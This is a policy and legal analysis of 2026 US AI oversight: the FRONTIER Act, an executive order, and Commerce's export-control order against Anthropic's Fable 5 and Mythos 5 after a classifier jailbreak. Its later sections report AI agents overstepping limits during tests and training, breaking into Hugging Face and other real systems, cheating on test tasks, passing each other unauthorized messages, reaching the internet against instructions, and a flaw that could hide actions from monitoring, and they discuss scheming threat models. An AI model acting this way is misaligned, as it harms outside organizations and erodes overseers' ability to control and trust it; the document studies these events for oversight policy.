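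No company could release such a system without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the 2024 bill. But a developer that had taken part and supplied what the department asked for could still release a model that failed every test.

The bill covered a wider range of risks. Its tests would check for loss of control, including a system subverting attempts to shut it down, and for "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. Developers would have to take part from the start of a training run, so officials might learn about a dangerous model before its release. Officials still could not stop the developer from using the model internally, because this bill also defined deployment as access outside the developer's custody.

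The senators left stronger powers for later. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, possibly with licensing, and the programme would also develop options as drastic as nationalization. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill contains no appeals procedure, perhaps because it does not empower officials to rule on a model's safety. PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

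### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration had generally opposed new AI rules, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview model alarmed some officials in April 2026. Anthropic limited the model's release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump was due to sign an order in May but called off the signing, saying he worried about America's lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

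He signed a softer version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The final order set the limit at 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

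The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask whether a model it was working on counted as a "covered frontier model", which depended on classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not necessarily qualify. If a model did qualify, the government would get access before the developer released it even to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

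Commerce had only a minor part. The Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security would lead the design of the scheme, and the Secretary of Commerce would be one of several officials they consulted. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were covered. None of these officials gained the power to delay a release if the tests went badly, and a developer could avoid the tests by staying out of the scheme.

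Section 3(c) of the order says that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. This only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, so the National Law Review goes too far in calling it an explicit prohibition on licensing. Section 5 adds that the order does not impair agencies' existing legal powers, which left Commerce free to use its export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

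## The June 2026 Commerce order against two Anthropic models

On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. Lutnick had formally restricted only exports, but no federal official had come closer to ordering an AI company to halt its activity.

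### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block answers to dangerous requests. A good enough "jailbreak", or way around these safeguards, would have given a Fable 5 user something close to Mythos 5.

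Officials had known about the launch. Two accounts of their role come from sources close to Anthropic, not from the government. One source said officials had worked with the company to test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other said only that the government had not objected.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report that Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. A White House official said the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof" (quoted in *Inside What Led the White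 House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, a presidential adviser, later said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. On either account, Anthropic received the order less than a day after first hearing of the problem.

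Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., barely a day after Amazon's call. The order took effect this quickly because Commerce did not have to prove anything first and Anthropic complied without waiting to see whether a court would help.

### What the letter required

The letter required Anthropic to "submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. It did not order the company to switch anything off. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement was to last until further notice and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

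In the letter, he gave a legal reason but hardly any facts to support it. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but did not explain how that might happen or why the restriction had to cover everyone else. Anthropic learned about the jailbreak from conversations, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence.

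The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company, in private, that it needs a licence from now on. Commerce usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, which takes time and gives everyone notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. No previously known letter, however, had covered every foreign national in the world.

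Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision before. Section 744.22(b) of the department's Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

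The deemed-export rule extended the order to foreigners living in the United States. The rule treats a release to them as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing a controlled design to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to France.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address indicates only a user's rough location. Many customers were also businesses with foreign staff. Since a mistake could have been a crime, it was safest to cut everyone off. Some domestic service might have continued if Lutnick had given the company a few weeks to build an identity check, or had barred only access from outside the United States.

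Under the order, Anthropic's foreign staff lost the right to use models they had helped to build, while their American colleagues could keep using them and even train them further. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

In the table, "American" includes permanent residents, and the approved organizations are those that Lutnick listed in a second letter on 26 June.

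| Who | Position from 12 June | Change on 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| American customers | Lawful to serve, but Anthropic switched both models off | Mythos 5 returned for approved organizations |
| Foreign customers | No access without a licence | Mythos 5 allowed for foreign staff of approved organizations |
| Anthropic's American employees | Free to use both models | None |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | No access without a licence | Mythos 5 allowed, Fable 5 still controlled |

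So for the last four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. The order never restricted what the company's American staff did with either model, so it would have done little against a model that was dangerous no matter who ran it.

Anthropic obeyed the order within hours and went further than it required. But Anthropic was an easy company to test such an order on. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, it publicly favoured regulation, and it kept its weights on servers where it could cut off access. Every customer could also see whether it had complied. None of this would hold for a company that had published its weights or was using a model in secret.

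### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities in software, and it found several. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, though all three are less capable than Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

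If those results are right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 that wasn't already available elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said the researchers had asked the sort of question that people defending software ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Moussouris had read the report because the company showed it to her. But officials could have checked the central claim by running the same prompts on GPT-5.5.

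The government's argument was stronger than the list of flaws suggests. Fable 5 was fit for public release only because its safeguards blocked access to Mythos 5's capabilities. A bypass that had produced only harmless results might later produce harmful ones, so a cautious official could reasonably treat any bypass as a warning. Sacks went much further and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

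Anthropic replied that it had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique had unlocked only requests within that margin. It said this was not a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole range of harmful abilities, and that nobody had found one.

On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. They had obtained malicious answers to single questions within hours. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that after two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim on 12 June that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had been benign or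 minor. It is unclear whether the British findings influenced Commerce.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that the government assessed frontier models independently. The center may well have been familiar with the model from testing it before the launch, but any assessment of what Amazon had found must have taken less than a day.

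On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about the Amazon report. But the British results weaken the claim that officials had no reason to worry about Fable 5.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

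Four days later, on 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, so some routine coding and debugging went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that describes the researchers' view fairly, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

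Lutnick's announcement referred only to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. They may also have had concerns that a better classifier on Fable 5 would not address. Semafor reports concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

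Anthropic improved a safeguard and promised closer cooperation at about the same time, and either could have been the condition for getting its models back. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore find it hard to know what it must do.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lawyers mostly doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export, at least for ordinary users, who never see the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department had advised in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not in itself an export. All three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

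In January 2026 the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked this power. That reading is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt about whether a power exists.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible reply that enough access to a model might amount to a transfer of the technology. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay finds this reply unconvincing because the regulations already exempt a similar case. Companies can release object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to foreigners in the United States without this counting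 as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the model's answers might qualify as technology if they helped somebody carry out a cyberattack, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. This would be a decent basis for controlling those answers, but a poor one for banning a Canadian from asking Fable 5 to summarize a contract, unless the safeguards were so weak that nobody could separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones.

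Export law applies most clearly to the models' weights, but these never left the servers. The Commerce Department's legal case was therefore strongest when it applied the order to the few foreign employees who handled the weights, and weakest when it applied the order to the public.

Section 744.22 was also a problematic basis for the order because it deals with military intelligence in a specific set of countries, while the order covered British and Japanese citizens as much as Russian ones. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but says that using this ground for a worldwide requirement was unprecedented.

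Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that if officials thought foreigners might gain access to dangerous capabilities, the careful course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. American courts have allowed officials to act first in cases involving putrid poultry and dangerous mines, but in those cases a statute clearly authorized the action and the owner could contest it afterwards.

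### Objections from Anthropic and Congress

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing anything, since none can prevent all jailbreaks. But in the statement it issued that night, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for something similar, with protection against political favouritism, in an essay earlier that month.

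It was unclear whether favouritism played a part in the order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and an official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. That would explain why only Anthropic received a letter, but it fits less well with the government's evidence, since other models could apparently do everything described in Amazon's report.

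On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). One of the four was Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. They wanted to know:

- which laws the department relied on, and what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk;
- whether other public models had the same ability, and whether officials had tested them against the same standard;
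- when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem;
- what criteria would decide whether the restriction ended, and who would apply them.

They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the Export Control Reform Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler addressed a related question at the July hearing, saying that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because is-informed letters do not require the formal sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications.

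That answer concerns licences, but the members had asked about an earlier step, the decision that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were emerging technologies. The statute partly supports Kessler, since it mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one kind of interim control. But it provides for such controls on technologies that the interagency process has already identified.

Kessler also spoke openly about how the department might use the episode, saying companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme in the executive order of 2 June. In June, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime".

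### What the shutdown cost

The losses are hard to estimate. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses probably depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Halting a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more damage.

The order still hurt some people. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and two French politicians urged Europeans to support their own AI companies. Anthropic lost sales of its most expensive model as it was preparing to go public.

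The order also undercut the administration's programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that the government's willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that officials no longer cared about that strategy (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). Martin Chorzempa, an analyst of technology and trade, said that every export control encourages foreign buyers to look for another supplier (Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026)). Some of the alternative suppliers in this case are Chinese.

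These problems arose largely because Commerce used export law. An order that stopped Fable 5 because it was dangerous would have interrupted service to a hospital in Leeds and one in Ohio alike, and the British would have had less reason to feel that their access depended on their nationality.

### What review Anthropic could have had

The one route the letter offered was to apply for a licence. The export regulations also let a company appeal an administrative action to the Under Secretary, who was Kessler, and his superior had signed the letter. Neither route would have involved anyone outside the department.

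Anthropic could have sued, but courts do not normally apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to export controls, so a judge would have had little reason to ask about the evidence on other models. The company would have had to argue that the Secretary had exceeded his statutory powers or violated the Constitution. The doubts about remote access gave it a respectable argument that he had exceeded his powers. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a company request an expedited hearing on the facts.

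Anthropic seems to have used none of these routes. It was willing to sue the government, and was already doing so over the Pentagon blacklist, but daily meetings offered a quicker way to get the order lifted, and a lawsuit might have damaged those talks.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, asked the court to set the order aside, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web (2026)). It also claimed that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which another statute protects from some controls. Anthropic was not a party to the case. When reporters asked about it, the company referred them to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve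 the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, which probably left a judge with little to decide. While the controls were in force, no court or independent expert body ruled on whether Fable 5 was dangerous, and no existing procedure was likely to discover a mistake by Lutnick. The absence of a known attack does not show whether the model was dangerous, because it was offline for almost the whole period.

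## Whether a halt order should reach internal use

The June order left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models. The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 would not have let officials stop a company from using its own model, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary do so. The case for this broader power was largely theoretical until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in training, testing or staff use had acted outside their instructions or intended limits, and had in some cases harmed outsiders.

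### The argument before the incidents

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out the theoretical case about internal use, which it calls internal deployment. A developer has its best model before its customers do, and outsiders cannot study a model that only the developer's staff can use.

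They expected the gap between internal and public models to grow. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company has a strong reason to use its best model for AI research. If that helps it build the next model sooner, its lead over competitors widens, and it may then release less to protect that lead. Some models might never be released.

Stix and colleagues worried about two outcomes. A "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers do not share, might help build its own successors and gain access to more and more resources before anyone noticed. Or a company might gain so much power from rapid internal progress that it could disrupt democratic government. A halt order would fit the first danger better, because the FRONTIER Act covers harm from a single incident, not a gradual concentration of power.

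The argument's proponents acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies use their own systems, and said there was no public evidence either way on whether companies did so with little scrutiny. They also addressed their recommendations to companies, asking them to test models for scheming before internal use and limit which employees could use them. But they found that rules for dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides often restrict access and use inside an organization, so a law that restricted internal use at AI companies would not be unusual.

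*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) argues that criticism often leads a company to fix a visible fault in a public product, but nobody outside the company can complain about a model they have never seen. If Fable 5 had been available only to Anthropic's staff, for example, Amazon could not have run the test that led to a better classifier.

### Four incidents in 2026

OpenAI had given some staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In May it announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the model sometimes worked around restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one internal test, it was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but after about an hour of trying it also published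 them on a public website. The harm was slight, and other entrants in a public programming contest used its method to set new records. OpenAI paused staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added closer monitoring and then restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. It did not say when the pause began.

That same day, OpenAI's security staff connected the company's agents to a much more serious incident. An agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions by itself, such as writing and running code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a cybersecurity test began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems and a cloud application run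 by another company's customer. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to customers, copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

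OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, eight days after the break-in started. Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, Hugging Face had already done so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In May, agents began leaving one another unauthorized messages during training, and an OpenAI team saw this later that month, along with forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. They had the affected system rebuilt, and testing resumed within days.

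OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real organizations' systems. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Three organizations suffered break-ins:

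- Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. It carried on after recognizing that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

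Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. On 27 July it told its testing partner and began contacting the three affected organizations. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organizations it had reached had noticed anything.

The last of the four incidents happened during training, on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no live internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). No harm to anyone outside the company came to light. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and then paused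 all training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models.

These are probably not the only cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations, including some federal agencies, about unauthorized activity by its agents. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions on government websites over the summer, apparently without obtaining nonpublic information.

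### What a power over releases would have missed

The table begins with the two incidents that a release-only power could not have affected at all.

| Incident | Stage | Harm to outsiders | Who stopped it, and how fast | Could a release-only power have reached it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Limited internal use, including an internal test | Slight | OpenAI; speed not disclosed | No, the model was only in internal use |
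| OpenAI's training run of 20 September | Training | None reported | OpenAI staff, about 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | No, the model was still in training |
| Hugging Face break-in | Testing, with warning signs in training | Private data and credentials taken | OpenAI, 8 days after the break-in began | Hardly: the main model was never meant for release, and withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from customers would not have ended its tests |
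| Anthropic's three break-ins | Testing | Data and credentials taken; malicious code run on 15 systems | Anthropic stopped its tests about three months after the earliest incidents; one model had stopped itself | Hardly: two of the models had outside users, but withdrawing them would not have ended the tests |

None of these incidents came close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill's threshold is based on the risk of such harm, so an official who knew on 12 July that agents had extensive control of Hugging Face's servers could have argued that much worse might follow. But the agents were looking for test answers, and stolen data and passwords probably do not count as property damage. On the public evidence, a halt order would have been hard to justify in any of the four cases.

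These incidents do show that a model can harm people outside the company even if its developer has not released it and never plans to. They also show that a company may not know what its models are doing. OpenAI took eight days to discover the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for about three months.

The incidents are weaker evidence for the dangers that Apollo described. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and its models mostly believed they were attacking a simulation. OpenAI's agents came closer to what Apollo described, since some abandoned their own tasks to gather access and passwords for the group. But a group of agents cheating on a test still falls far short of a model secretly working against its developer for months.

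### Research and safety testing

A halt order that stopped both testing and monitored internal use might prevent a company from ever finding out how dangerous its model is. Although three of the four incidents involved tests, which is a reason to let officials stop them, Anthropic calls these tests a critical step towards releasing a model safely because they show which safeguards the model needs. It runs them without the usual safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. OpenAI makes a similar argument for letting staff use a new model under close monitoring, which revealed failures it had not found in earlier tests.

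An order could often deal with the danger without stopping the research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested how likely a model was to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of exercise. The likelihood could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. So the internal version was far more dangerous to outsiders than a public version would have been, in large part because of how the company ran it. The Secretary could, for example, require live monitoring and let the tests continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, already sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, so an order that distinguished among the three would fit how at least one company works.

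Organizations other than the developer also run tests. OpenAI has described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on outside services. A power over deployment alone would not cover such tests, because the bill's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

Companies might also stop looking for problems. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and notified victims who had noticed nothing. If a search like that could lead to a company losing the use of its best model, its lawyers might advise against searching. The bill's requirement of a present or impending danger offers some protection, because a fault the company has already fixed would not normally qualify. But officials would have to agree that the fault was fixed.

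### What outsiders can see

The secrecy that makes internal use worrying would also make it hard to regulate. When OpenAI's managers allowed testing to resume in July, they did not understand what another team had seen in May, and a Commerce official would have known even less. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that governments generally know little about how companies use AI internally, and that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system.

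Even investigators invited by a company can examine only what it lets them see. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore did not investigate the missed warning in May or the final six days before OpenAI noticed anything. In October, the two organizations reported that a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

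This is a serious objection to relying on a halt power alone, but it does not justify leaving internal use out of the law. Officials will sometimes learn of a danger from an employee, a victim or the company itself, and would then need authority to act. Hugging Face, for example, detected its intruder before OpenAI did, although OpenAI was needed to establish whose agents were responsible.

### Defensive uses

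A complete ban on internal use could also make other people less safe. While testing its own defences in the autumn, OpenAI used teams of agents that found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web depends on. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems, and Brotli's maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI reported it. OpenAI also relies increasingly on AI models to monitor other models during training and testing, according to Fortune (2026), so an order that stopped all internal use might stop this monitoring too.

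OpenAI's agents did this work during the pause that followed the September incident. The company had made further security testing a condition of resuming. It is unclear whether the agents doing the testing ran on the paused models, but either way the pause allowed defensive work, and a government order could allow it too.

The exception would be difficult to write, however, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it begin with the same search. Commerce and Anthropic disagreed over this in June. An exception limited to named staff on isolated machines would be easier to apply than one that depended on the purpose of each request.

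### Companies that stop by themselves

The best argument against covering internal use is that companies have shown they will stop. Anthropic halted its tests on the day it saw a problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. OpenAI paused staff access to its long-horizon model and later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

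In August, OpenAI acted before any harm had occurred. An unreleased model called Astra performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out its highest level of cybersecurity risk, so the company paused any Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. In its published explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

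These decisions were expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, according to Virtualization Review. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI bore these costs without a government order, and it could stop a run much faster than a department could draft an order to stop it.

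OpenAI did not always stop in time, though. On 26 August it announced that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Less than a month later, the September run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If that alert was in the most severe category, which is unclear, OpenAI missed its new deadline by about two hours.

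The company also decides when to start again. In July it resumed testing within days of a security incident, and the Hugging Face break-in followed. In the autumn it waited longer and first searched its systems for weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count seems to start from the incident on 20 September. Condon reports that the wider pause began hours after a disclosure on 25 September, so some of the other work may have stopped for less than a week.

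A halt order probably would not have improved the outcome in any of the four cases. By the time officials could have learned enough to issue one, the company had already stopped the activity itself. The power would matter if a company knew of a grave danger and refused to stop, or insisted on resuming too soon. No public case fits that description yet. But Congress gave mine inspectors the power to clear a mine because some operators ignore danger, and the AI companies that have paused so far may not be typical. They chose to publish their failures, which a company struggling to keep up with a competitor might not do.

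### The incentive to keep a risky model in-house

If the Secretary could stop only releases, a company with a dangerous model could avoid an order by not releasing it. Its staff could keep using the model for research, where outsiders would be least likely to notice a problem. A bad test result would then give the company a reason to keep the model internal rather than stop using it.

A law that covered only releases would give AI companies another reason to hold models back from release, which Stix and colleagues expected them to do for competitive reasons even without regulation. This incentive has limits, because companies need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. But a delay of a few months might cost a company little if the model was helping its researchers build a better successor in the meantime.

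There is no public evidence that a company has kept a model in-house to avoid regulators. OpenAI did not release the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, but it had always intended that model for research. But the June order shows how an incentive to keep models in-house could arise, because Anthropic's American engineers could lawfully have used Fable 5 to work on the company's next model while the public had no access to Fable 5.

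## The FRONTIER Act: when the Secretary could issue an order and what it could stop

Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The same finding would justify an order covering any of the three, so a company could receive one even if it kept the model in-house and had no customers.

Lori Trahan has promised a rewrite, but the July text is still the only version available. The main change reported so far would let stronger state laws remain in force alongside the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is unclear whether she also plans to change section 8.

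### The trigger

The condition for an order comes from two definitions, one inside the other. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

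- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
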